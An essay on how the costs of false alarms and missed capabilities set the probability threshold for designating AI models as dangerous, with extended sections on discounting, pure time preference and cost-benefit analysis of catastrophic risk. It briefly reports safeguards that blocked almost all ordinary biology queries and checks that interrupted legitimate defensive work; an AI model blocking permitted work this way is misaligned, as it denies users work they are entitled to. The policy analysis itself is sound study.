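# Discounting, Extinction and Future Generations in Thresholds for Catastrophic AI Capabilities

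## How the costs of two errors set a capability threshold

Developers test advanced AI models for abilities that could help cause a catastrophe, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. If a model reaches a stated level of such an ability, called the *capability threshold*, the developer adds safeguards, delays the release or restricts who may use the model. Treating a model this way is called *designation*. A developer can err by treating a dangerous model as harmless, which is a missed capability (a false negative), or by treating a harmless model as dangerous, which is a false alarm (a false positive).

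How much evidence should trigger designation depends on how much worse the first error is than the second. For most hazards, the deaths and costs of the next few years are enough to make that comparison. The comparison is harder for a catastrophe that might kill everyone, because it also depends on how much a death in fifty years matters compared with a death today, whether people who would never exist count at all, and what humanity loses by delaying a useful technology.

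### Testing for a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is one that would make severe harm more likely if people could use the model without special protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two in biology and chemistry, CB-1 and CB-2. A model has CB-1 if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training make and use weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons.

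*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to settle first which decision the result will inform, then describe who might do harm and how, and then identify the abilities those people need but lack. Its example is a software developer who works at a power plant or similar site and wants to attack it. This person can already program and knows the plant, so testing a model for either skill is of little use. The threshold is set instead at an ability the person lacks, which is moving through the plant's network without setting off standard security tools. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind maps a threshold to a score on a set of tasks. A low score supports the "inability" argument that the model cannot do the harm and so needs no mitigations.

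A score is only indirect evidence of an ability. If the flaw in a hacking exercise appeared in the training data, the model may have memorized the answer. Cutting off the internet prevents the model from looking the answer up online, but it also makes the exercise less realistic, because real attackers have the internet. Scores can also understate ability. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did worse on some weapons tests because it refused to help, and took several scores from an earlier version without the refusal training.

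The results for that model were still mixed. On two long virology tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had marked as notable, and on virology questions with images it scored 0.58 against an expert average of 0.221. When asked to design DNA fragments that evade screening by gene-synthesis companies, it met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, though Anthropic doubts that this test reflects real-world success. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero. Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, and treated this one as if it did.

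Trials with human participants can be even noisier. Reflection, the developer of a model named Beam, gave 20 people five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports no statistically significant result and one large outlier, and concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial is too small to support that conclusion. It also compared the two models only with each other, and both could be useful even if it found no difference between them.

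Someone still has to interpret the score. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop in which two groups of experts worked from the same results on hacking tasks. One group thought that solving the complex tasks would be a significant advantage to cybercriminals, and its risk estimates were higher than the other group's. The decision-maker ends up with a probability, q, that the model has the capability, given the test results and the experts' judgments.

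### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm people will accept. A risk threshold might be that the chance of cybercriminals using a model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A model may cross a capability threshold without crossing a risk threshold. For example, it may be able to explain how to make a weapon while the risk stays low because few people want one, those who do cannot get access to the model, or society has good defences.

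Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds because risk is what ultimately matters. But they worry that risk is hard to measure, since AI has caused few disasters to learn from and rare, enormous events are hard to estimate in any field. They therefore recommend that companies set a risk threshold, trace the paths to harm to find which capabilities would push risk above it, and rely mainly on those capability thresholds for decisions. Even in this role, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

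Gekker and colleagues agree, partly because experts should be able to reach consensus on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Chemists' ratings of Mythos 5.1 suggest that this advantage is smaller than it sounds.

Choosing an acceptable level of risk requires moral judgments. Koessler and colleagues list several, including how much to value a human life and future generations, how cautious to be under high uncertainty, and how to balance false negatives against false positives. They recommend a "margin of safety" that widens as the harm becomes larger and harder to reverse, but they don't specify how wide it should be. They point out that companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they develop or release a model.

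The judgments on that list are connected, because anyone who has assigned a cost to each of the two errors, including any cost to future generations, can calculate the width of the margin.

### The rule

Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed capability, each measured against the correct decision about the same model. The correct decision then costs zero by definition. (Bad things may still happen after it, but no better choice was open.)

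| | The model has the capability | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Designate | 0 | C_FP |
| Do not designate | C_FN | 0 |

Leaving the model alone has an expected cost of q × C_FN. Designating it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FP. Designation is therefore the cheaper choice when

q × C_FN > (1 − q) × C_FP

and solving for q gives

q > q* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) = 1 / (1 + K), where K = C_FN / C_FP.

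The *cost ratio*, K, is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. The capability threshold is the level of capability that counts as dangerous, and the *designation threshold*, q*, is how probable it must be that a model has reached that level before it is designated as dangerous. When K is 1, q* is 50%. It falls to 10% when K is 9 and to 1% when K is 99. Once K is large, q* is close to 1/K, so doubling the cost of a miss roughly halves q*.

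This rule is standard decision theory. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) uses it for approving a factory process, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses it for deciding which computer-security alerts to escalate. The security paper adds the precaution of escalating highly uncertain alerts even when their probability is slightly below the threshold. This makes sense if the probabilities are unreliable, but it counts the same concern twice if q already reflects the uncertainty and K already reflects how bad a miss would be.

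The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer the cost ratio from a developer's behaviour. A developer that waits to act until a model is more likely than not to have the capability behaves as if the two errors were equally bad. OpenAI did not wait for confirmation in the case of Astra, a model with strong hacking skills. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, states that the company "cannot rule out" the most serious level of cyber capability, and announces a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

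In further tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the designation on 1 September. Anthropic had acted on similar grounds a year earlier. Its *System card* (2025) records that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached one of its weapons thresholds, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards.

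Neither company gave a probability, and "cannot rule out" could mean anything from a fraction of 1% to 50%. The lower the probability, the larger K must be to justify acting on it. Official verdicts can also be misleading. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 but still gave it expanded biology safeguards, which counts as at least a partial designation under the rule.

### A running example

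The cost of a missed capability is the chance of catastrophe that a dangerous model adds when nobody takes precautions, multiplied by the size of the catastrophe and by the share of the added risk that designation would avert. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) splits the added chance into how often attackers try and how likely they are to succeed at each step. It first estimates both for attackers with little or no help from AI, then uses experts' estimates of how much AI adds.

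C_FN depends on the share of harm that designation would avert, and safeguards don't prevent all misuse. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for the company's previous model, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve. Designation also averts less harm if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model without safeguards. C_FN is then lower, which is a reason to set a higher threshold. Koessler and colleagues see a danger that every company could use this reasoning to justify behaving recklessly because the others will.

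Now for some numbers. Suppose that a false alarm costs $20 billion in delayed release, lost use and extra security. Suppose that a missed capability adds a 1-in-10,000 chance that all 8 billion people now alive will die, counting only the risk that designation would have removed. (A dangerous model might add 1 in 8,000 without precautions, say, with designation removing four fifths of it.) Put $1 million on each life. This is a *value of a statistical life*: what people together pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. Then

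C_FN = 8 billion × $1 million × 1/10,000 = $800 billion

K = $800 billion / $20 billion = 40

q* = 1/41, or about 2.4%.

A developer with these costs should designate a model even if it very probably lacks the capability, because the developer would accept up to 40 false alarms to avoid one miss.

All of these figures are round numbers chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured them. The $800 billion also leaves out the cost of precautions when the model really is dangerous, which strictly should be subtracted from C_FN. If precautions cost $20 billion either way, subtracting that amount changes K to 39 and q* to 2.5%, a difference too small to matter beside the uncertainty in everything else.

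The example also implies a risk threshold of 1 in 410,000. This is the avoidable chance of extinction (1/41 × 1/10,000) that a developer accepts by leaving a model alone at exactly q*.

The threshold q* also determines how strong a reassuring test result must be. In odds, q* is 1 to 40. If experts initially think a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4, a reassuring result must be at least ten times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one before the developer can safely skip designation. A 20-person trial will rarely provide evidence that strong.

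The $20 billion is a guess, but the kinds of cost it covers are real. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Anthropic launched the model, it blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that cut these hand-overs by about 85%.

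Those blocked questions are false positives about single queries, and a developer bears their cost even when it has judged the model correctly. When the alarm about the model is false, all of the blocking is waste. Narrower safeguards that still stop dangerous requests reduce this waste and so lower q*. If a false alarm costs $10 billion, the threshold falls to about 1.2%. Gekker and colleagues also mention a non-financial harm, which is that people may stop trusting overly strict tests by the time a real danger appears.

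### Where the future enters

The example treats the 8 billion deaths as immediate, but a stolen or misused model might do its harm years after the decision. Economists usually apply a discount rate, which gives later harm less weight.

The $800 billion also covers only people now alive. Extinction would also prevent the existence of everyone who might have come after them, and whether that makes it worse, and by how much, is a separate moral question. A false alarm can do more harm than reducing this year's revenue. If the model would have sped up medicine or economic growth, the delay also deprives later people of some of the benefit, and a restriction that nobody ever lifts could eliminate the benefit altogether.

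Each of these can move the threshold a long way. The adjustments below are arbitrary and only show the direction and rough scale.

| Change to the example | C_FN | C_FP | K | q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $800 billion | $20 billion | 40 | 2.4% |
| The deaths come later and count half | $400 billion | $20 billion | 20 | 4.8% |
| Counting future people makes extinction ten times as bad | $8 trillion | $20 billion | 400 | 0.25% |
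| Lost future benefits make a false alarm ten times as costly | $800 billion | $200 billion | 4 | 20% |

In practice, the changes happen together. A lower discount rate gives more weight both to deaths decades from now and to the benefits that a false alarm would delay or destroy, so it can raise or lower q*.

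## Pure time preference and growth discounting

A false alarm costs money straight away, but a missed capability may not kill anyone for years. To compare the two errors, a decision-maker must decide how much less a harm counts because it comes later. Economists have worked on this question for about a century. Lately they have argued about it mostly over climate change, since cutting emissions costs money today and many of the people who would benefit are not yet born.

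Later costs might be counted less for two reasons. *Pure time preference* gives wellbeing less weight only because it comes later. *Growth discounting* gives money less weight because later people will probably be richer, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Both reasons apply to a lost dollar, but growth discounting barely applies to a death. An analyst who discounts deaths as if they were dollars can understate the weight of deaths a century from now by a factor of nearly fifty.

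### The Ramsey rule

Suppose a person today gives up k dollars of consumption so that someone t years from now can consume one dollar more. The present value of that future dollar is the largest k for which the trade is still worthwhile. Consumption here covers everything people use and enjoy, including things without a market price, such as clean air.

Let u(c) be the wellbeing of someone who consumes c dollars a year, and let u′(c) be the extra wellbeing that one more dollar brings. The person today loses k × u′(c_0). The later person gains u′(c_t), which pure time preference at the yearly rate ρ reduces to e^(−ρt) × u′(c_t). The trade breaks even when

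k = e^(−ρt) × u′(c_t) / u′(c_0).

Economists usually assume that u′(c) = c^(−η). The number η sets how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Someone with twice the income gets half as much from the dollar if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. If consumption grows at a steady yearly rate g, then c_t = c_0 × e^(gt), so u′(c_t)/u′(c_0) = e^(−ηgt) and

k = e^(−ρt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−rt), where r = ρ + ηg.

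The equation for r, the *social discount rate* for consumption, is the *Ramsey rule*. Economists derived it from a 1928 paper on saving by Frank Ramsey.

Growth, g, is a forecast, and it can be negative. If future people are poorer than people today, growth discounting makes their dollars worth more than ours. The choice of η is partly ethical. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, describes a thought experiment in which someone carries money in a leaky bucket from a person with £50,000 to a person with £20,000. Anyone who thinks the transfer is worthwhile until 60% leaks away has an η of 1, and anyone who would accept a leak of up to 80% has an η of about 1.75. People's behaviour doesn't settle the value either, since their insurance purchases suggest an η between 2 and 4, while British income tax in the late 1990s implied 1.3 or 1.4.

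The rule works only for small changes, and the death of everyone alive is about as large a change as there could be. Greaves points out that when two possible futures differ greatly, an analyst has to compare the wellbeing in them directly, because the value of a dollar differs too much between them.

### Stern's and Nordhaus's rates

Nicholas Stern, an economist who reviewed the costs of climate change for the British government in 2006, set ρ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4% a year. Stern thought later wellbeing counts as much as present wellbeing, and included the 0.1% only to account for the chance that humanity dies out from an unrelated cause. With these values, strong, immediate action on emissions was worth its cost.

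William Nordhaus, who built DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy, favoured a much slower start. The Cato Institute's *how should we value future* gives his baseline rate as 5.5%, with a ρ of 1.5%. These figures are consistent if η is 2 and growth is 2%, as in Greaves's table of published values, since 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 5.5. However, Greaves lists ρ as 1% and the total as 5%, while *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts his long-term rate at 4.5%. Some of this spread probably comes from the choice of horizon, because the discount rate in DICE changes over time as growth does.

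| Present value of $1 of harm | Stern, 1.4% | Nordhaus, 4.5% | Nordhaus, 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | 87 cents | 64 cents | 59 cents |
| In 100 years | 25 cents | 1.2 cents | 0.5 cents |

These figures and those below assume annual compounding. A benefit ten years away is worth 1.5 times as much today at Stern's rate as at 5.5%, and a benefit a hundred years away is worth more than 50 times as much. This is why Nordhaus could trace nearly the whole disagreement about climate policy to the discount rate.

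This dispute is only partly about how much we should care about future generations, though people often describe it that way. Of the 4.1 percentage points between 1.4% and 5.5%, pure time preference accounts for 1.4. The other 2.7 come from ηg, because Nordhaus assumed faster growth and gave more weight to later people being richer. The distinction matters little for valuing property flooded in 2126, but a great deal for counting deaths.

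Other economists were wary of both positions. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) doubted Stern's very low rate but argued that economists are much less sure of the right rate than they tend to think.

### What economists and philosophers recommend

Drupp and colleagues tried to find everyone who had published on social discounting in a leading economics journal since 2000. In 2014, they asked the 627 people they found for long-run world values of ρ, η, g and the risk-free interest rate. They asked separately which discount rate an international body should use for projects that affect later generations, so respondents could recommend a rate that differed from the Ramsey rule's. In the main round, 185 economists gave numbers. Another 38 answered after the survey closed. Drupp and colleagues compared the two groups, ran other standard checks,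 and found no consistent bias.

The median recommended rate was 2% and the mean was 2.3%. Answers ranged from 0% to 10%, but more than three quarters of the economists found 2% acceptable. They disagreed more about ρ. The most common answer was zero, and 38% chose a value between 0% and 0.1%. But the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%, and one respondent chose 8%.

Most of the economists surveyed by Drupp and colleagues did not apply the Ramsey rule to their own inputs. When Drupp and colleagues did so, the mean rate was 1.2 percentage points higher than the mean the economists had recommended. The economists' comments suggest that this was because many wanted a lower rate to account for uncertainty about future growth, or for nature becoming scarcer as other goods become plentiful.

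Economists have no special training in ethics, so Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers who had written about discounting (*Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, 2023). They found only 46, of whom 29 replied and 15 gave any numerical answers.

| Median answer | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Social discount rate | 2.0% | 2.4% |
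| Pure time preference, ρ | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| η | 1 | 1.25 |
| Weight on ethics rather than market returns | 70% | 80% |

The last column is a rough guide at best, because each figure comes from only 10 to 14 philosophers. The philosophers discount future wellbeing less than the economists do and, at the median, give more weight to the poor. These differences partly offset each other, so the two groups' discount rates for money are similar. Nesje and colleagues put both sets of medians into an updated DICE and got almost the same cost for a ton of carbon dioxide, $219 for the philosophers and $227 for the economists. If the two groups were valuing future lives instead of money, the growth term would no longer offset the difference between their values of ρ.

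A newer survey, *The Discounting Premium Puzzle* (Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng, 2022), reports that three quarters of the economists surveyed would adjust the discount rate to a project's risk. Financial markets already discount an investment more heavily if it pays off mainly in good times, and less heavily if it pays off in bad times, as insurance does. By the same reasoning, spending to avert a disaster should get a lower rate than spending on a new airport. The economists who wanted a single rate for all projects did not agree on whether to base it on the average cost of capital, the government's borrowing cost or the Ramsey rule.

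### The dispute over pure time preference

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, and Ramsey after him, held that wellbeing matters equally whenever it occurs. A broken leg, for example, hurts as much in 2090 as in 2030. Ramsey called discounting future wellbeing "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "the weakness of the imagination". Even small discount rates have large effects over time because they compound. At a ρ of 1.5%, a person's wellbeing in 50 years counts for about half of ours, and one death today outweighs 1,700 deaths 500 years from now.

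The economist Tyler Cowen added an argument against pure time preference that does not start from impartiality. Greaves illustrates it with Sarah, who could live in this century or the next. She would be slightly better off in the next century, and nobody else would be affected. With a positive ρ, her living later can still count as the worse outcome. Anyone who accepts that a change is an improvement if it helps someone and harms nobody must therefore give up pure time preference, at least in cases like this.

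Pure time preference also raises a problem about the past. If the discount covers the past too, so that earlier events count for more, a death in 1526 was 1,700 times as bad as a death today, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, people can foresee regretting their own choices. In Greaves's example, Ben gives each day's pleasure 60% less weight than the day before's. On Monday, he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday, both days count equally to him, and he wishes he had waited. Greaves thinks this is a fairly mild fault, since Ben never tries to reverse a plan halfway through, and a defender of pure time preference could probably accept it.

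Those who defend a positive ρ often appeal to how people behave. Nordhaus argued that economists can observe the discount rate as the return on capital, and cited returns of around 6%. Even a rate of 4% would require a ρ of 2.7% under Stern's own values for η and g. Nordhaus thought that choosing a lower rate on ethical grounds meant taking the position of a world planner, "perhaps stoking the dying embers of the British Empire".

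However, market rates are weak evidence about ρ. They show how people trade their own consumption this year against consumption later in their lives, whereas ρ concerns trades between different people, and the later people have no say in the market. Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit drew this distinction in 1992. The economist Stephen Marglin thought that a democratic government should nonetheless represent only its present citizens, while Arthur Pigou, a generation earlier, thought that the state is also a trustee for people not yet born.

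Nordhaus had a better argument, based on the opportunity cost of money. The Cato Institute gives the example of spending $10 trillion now to prevent $100 trillion of climate damage in a century. Invested at 3%, the same $10 trillion would grow to more than $190 trillion, enough to compensate the victims and leave a surplus. This is a good reason to discount money at roughly the market return, provided somebody actually invests it and pays it out a century later. It is a much weaker reason to discount deaths, because money can't compensate people who have died, and after an extinction nobody would be left to receive it.

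Kenneth Arrow, another economist, objected that treating all generations equally requires too much of the present one. He calculated that, on plausible-looking assumptions, a zero ρ would require people to save more than two thirds of their income. Similar numbers arise in a simple model where all income comes from capital with a fixed return R. In the best plan, consumption grows at (R − ρ)/η a year, and people must save a share (R − ρ)/(ηR) of their income to sustain that growth. When ρ is zero, the share is 1/η, whatever the return. With an η of 1.5, people must therefore save two thirds of their income for the benefit of descendants who will be much richer than they are.

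Raising η to 3 lowers the share to one third, and several economists have concluded from results like Arrow's that η should be higher and ρ should stay at zero. The objection is also weak when applied to a single precaution. The $20 billion false alarm in the running example costs about 0.02% of a year's world output, which is not an excessive sacrifice for the present generation.

A third defence of pure time preference rests on special ties. Parents may put their own children ahead of strangers, and the economists Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn argued that a generation may likewise care less about more distant descendants. One of the philosophers who answered Nesje and colleagues agreed that giving more weight to those "nearer and dearer to us" is acceptable, and in many contexts required. But Cowen and Parfit argued that someone can accept such partiality without believing that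 later wellbeing is worth less. For example, a father who saves his daughter instead of two strangers need not think that her death would be worse than both of theirs.

A constant yearly rate also matches special ties poorly. People feel closer to their grandchildren than to their great-great-grandchildren, but hardly anyone feels closer to the people of 2400 than to the people of 2500, and a constant ρ of 1.5% would give the people of 2400 more than four times as much weight. Over short periods, special ties give no reason to discount at all, because most of the people whom a catastrophe in ten years would kill are alive today, including the decision-maker's own family.

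### Discounting lives and discounting money

Growth discounting rests on the claim that an extra dollar benefits richer people less than poorer people. But richer people benefit no less from an extra year of life, and they would pay more dollars for it. This rise in the money value of life cancels the fall in the value of the dollar.

To see this, set the scale of wellbeing so that zero is a life just barely worth living. A year of life at time t then contains wellbeing of u(c_t), and one more dollar adds u′(c_t), so the year is worth u(c_t)/u′(c_t) dollars to the person who lives it. Converting those dollars to today's means multiplying by the growth discount factor, u′(c_t)/u′(c_0):

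[u(c_t) / u′(c_t)] × [u′(c_t) / u′(c_0)] = u(c_t) / u′(c_0).

The term u′(c_t) cancels, leaving the wellbeing in the future year, converted into dollars at today's exchange rate between the two. Only pure time preference still reduces this value, by the factor e^(−ρt).

If life is just worth living at a consumption of $1,000 a year and η is 1, wellbeing is ln(consumption/$1,000). A year of life for someone who consumes $10,000 is then worth about $23,000. After 50 years of 2% growth, a typical person consumes about $27,000, and a year of life is worth about $89,000. Growth discounting multiplies that by 0.37, which gives $33,000 in today's terms. The future year is worth somewhat more than the present one in this example because a richer life contains more wellbeing. Many people would refuse to rank lives by income in this way and would count every life-year equally. Growth discounting would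 then exactly cancel the rise in the dollar value of a life-year.

The mistake is to discount at the full money rate while leaving the value of life where it was. In this example, an analyst who did so would multiply $23,000 by 0.37 and get $8,600, about a quarter of the correct figure, even with ρ at zero. A general formula helps to spot the error. If the money value of a life rises by ε% whenever income rises by 1%, then lives lose weight at the yearly rate

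ρ + ηg − εg.

Keeping the value of a life fixed means setting ε to zero and discounting lives at the full rate r. Raising it in line with income means setting ε to 1, which removes the growth term if η is 1 but leaves an unjustified discount of 2% a year if η is 2 and g is 2%. The derivation above implies that ε should be at least as large as η.

The error is very large over long periods. At Nordhaus's 5.5% discount rate and with a fixed value of life, preventing one death today would be worth as much as preventing 211 deaths in a century. At his ρ of 1.5% alone, it would be worth as much as preventing between four and five. Even someone who entirely rejects Stern's view of future generations has no reason to accept the figure of 211.

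### When the discount rate is uncertain

The surveys leave a wide range of defensible rates. The natural response is to take the average, but Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that averaging the rates gives the wrong answer over long periods. What needs averaging is the *discount factor*, the present value of a future dollar. If the rate r_i has probability p_i, the expected present value of a dollar in year t is

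p_1 e^(−r_1 t) + p_2 e^(−r_2 t) + …

and the single constant rate that gives the same value falls as t grows.

Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A dollar received in 100 years is worth 37 cents today at 1% and about a tenth of a cent at 7%, for an average of 18.5 cents. A constant rate of 1.7%, far below the 4% midpoint, would give the same result. The 7% case contributes almost nothing, so nearly all of the value comes from the possibility that the rate is low.

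| Years ahead | Constant rate with the same effect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 1.2% |

As the horizon lengthens, the equivalent rate tends to the lowest rate that has any probability. How small a probability should have this influence is open to question. Many analysts have ignored the effect. Newell and Pizer (2001), in *Discounting Benefits of CC Mitigation*, observed that most climate models use a single constant rate, commonly between 2% and 7%.

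Christian Gollier found a puzzle in Weitzman's argument in 2004. One could carry a present dollar forward instead of discounting a future dollar back to the present. Invested for 100 years, a dollar becomes $2.70 at 1% and $868 at 7%, for an average of about $435. On this calculation, a dollar in a century is worth less than a quarter of a cent today, and the equivalent rate rises towards the highest possible value as the horizon lengthens. Both calculations look reasonable, yet their results differ by a factor of about 80.

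Each of them adds up dollars from very different futures as if every dollar were equally useful. A world in which capital earns 7% for a century is likely to be extremely rich, so the $868 does its owners less good than the same sum would today. Averaging wellbeing instead of dollars corrects this. Greaves reports a wide consensus that something like Weitzman's result survives the correction, although economists still disagree about why and under exactly what conditions.

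For lives, the relevant uncertainty is mostly about ρ, an ethical disagreement that no future data will settle. Weitzman averaged over it anyway in 2001, when he combined the opinions of 2,160 economists into a single declining rate. Arrow and others maintain that ethical and factual uncertainty need different treatment, though Greaves notes that they gave no argument for this and proposed no alternative.

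### How the date of the catastrophe moves the threshold

In the running example, a false alarm costs $20 billion and a missed capability $800 billion, so K is 40 and q* is 2.4%. Now suppose that the deaths would come ten years after the decision, while the developer still pays for a false alarm immediately. At a discount rate r the cost ratio becomes

K = 40 / (1 + r)^10.

Stern's rate of 1.4% gives a K of 34.8 and a q* of 2.8%. A rate of 7%, which US agencies have sometimes used, gives a K of 20.3 and a q* of 4.7%. The table adds later dates and the values of ρ alone, keeping the number of deaths fixed and the value of each life at $1 million.

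| Yearly discount on deaths | q*, deaths in 10 years | q*, deaths in 30 years | q*, deaths in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% (Stern's ρ) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 1.4% (Stern's r) | 2.8% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus's ρ) | 2.8% | 3.8% | 10% |
| 5.5% (Nordhaus's r) | 4.1% | 11% | 84% |
| 7% | 4.7% | 16% | 96% |

For deaths within about ten years, the discount rate matters little. Even raising it from 0% to 7%, which is the wrong rate for lives anyway, only doubles the threshold. Doubling the cost of a false alarm or halving the chance of catastrophe would have the same effect, and nobody knows either figure to within a factor of two. A developer who starts with a 20% suspicion that a model is dangerous would still need fairly strong evidence to skip designation. Reassuring test results would have to be about five times as likely from a harmless model as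 from a dangerous one, instead of ten times.

When the deaths are a century away, the decision depends on the discount rate. At 7%, with a fixed value of life, a developer would leave a model alone even at a 95% probability that it was dangerous. At that rate, wasting $20 billion and taking a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone are equally costly if the deaths are 55 years away, and beyond that the developer should worry more about the waste. Discounting only by ρ avoids this result, even at Nordhaus's higher value. A developer undecided between Stern's ρ and Nordhaus's could average the two discount factors, as Weitzman did, and would get a threshold of 4.2% for deaths a century away.

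The date of the catastrophe is usually also unknown, and the same method applies. Suppose the catastrophe is equally likely to come in 2 years or in 50, and the developer discounts deaths at 5.5% a year. Using the average date of 26 years gives a threshold of 9.1%. Averaging the discount factors for the two dates gives 4.9%, because the possible early catastrophe accounts for most of the expected discounted harm.

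## Cost-benefit estimates that count only people alive today

The running example gives no weight to people not yet born, but a missed capability still costs 40 times as much as a false alarm, because a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, made an early case for this kind of calculation in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), he was one of the first to argue that cost-benefit analysis is useful for extinction risks even when the probabilities are little better than informed speculation. In 2007, Jason Matheny estimated that halving this century's risk of an extinction-level asteroid strike would be worth much more than it cost.

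Two more recent estimates include AI. One covers a package of precautions against several catastrophes, and the other covers spending on AI risk alone.

### What a small cut in risk is worth

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 17%. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

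The precautions they price include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. The listed items come to about $320 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion. About $300 billion of this is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI. They assume the whole package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.

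Since such a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, the cut lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. The rest is multiplication:

330 million × 0.055% = 181,500 expected American lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 = $646 billion.

The $7 million is the lowest value of a statistical life that the US Department of Transportation uses. In the last line, the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later, discounted at 7%. That rate is too high for lives, as the previous section argued, so it understates the benefit. The benefit still exceeds the $400 billion cost, without counting anyone outside the United States.

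Some Americans who would be alive in 2035 are not alive now. Shulman and Thornley calculate that people already alive would receive about 80% of the life-years saved. Counting only those people's share leaves $517 billion in benefits, so the package still passes a cost-benefit test.

These inputs are deliberately cautious, and the ones that Shulman and Thornley think more reasonable give a far larger benefit.

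| | Cautious inputs | Preferred inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in risk over the decade | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit divided by cost | 1.6 | just over 20 |

The ratio rises about twelvefold. The higher value of life contributes a factor of 1.7 and the lower discount rate a factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of five comes from the size of the cut in risk, which is a judgment unsupported by any trial or historical record. With the preferred value of life and discount rate, the package would break even with a much smaller cut of 0.025 percentage points, or 1 in 4,000.

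The result is more sensitive to the dollar value placed on life than the ratio of 20 suggests. American health analysts often cite $50,000 as the most that a medical treatment should cost per year of healthy life gained. Shulman and Thornley object that this figure has no principled basis and has not kept up with inflation since the 1990s, and they suggest an updated figure would exceed $100,000. With the cautious inputs otherwise unchanged, the package barely passes at $100,000 a year, where the benefit is $412 billion, and fails at $50,000.

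The pandemic part has better evidence, because pandemics as damaging as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, by one estimate. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic precautions cost.

The same reasoning applies to a model that might help someone make a pathogen. Suppose that missing this capability adds an avoidable 1% chance of a pandemic as costly as COVID-19. The expected cost to the United States alone is then $160 billion. If a false alarm costs $20 billion, K is 8 and q* is 11%. This calculation does not include any risk of extinction.

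### How much to spend on AI risk

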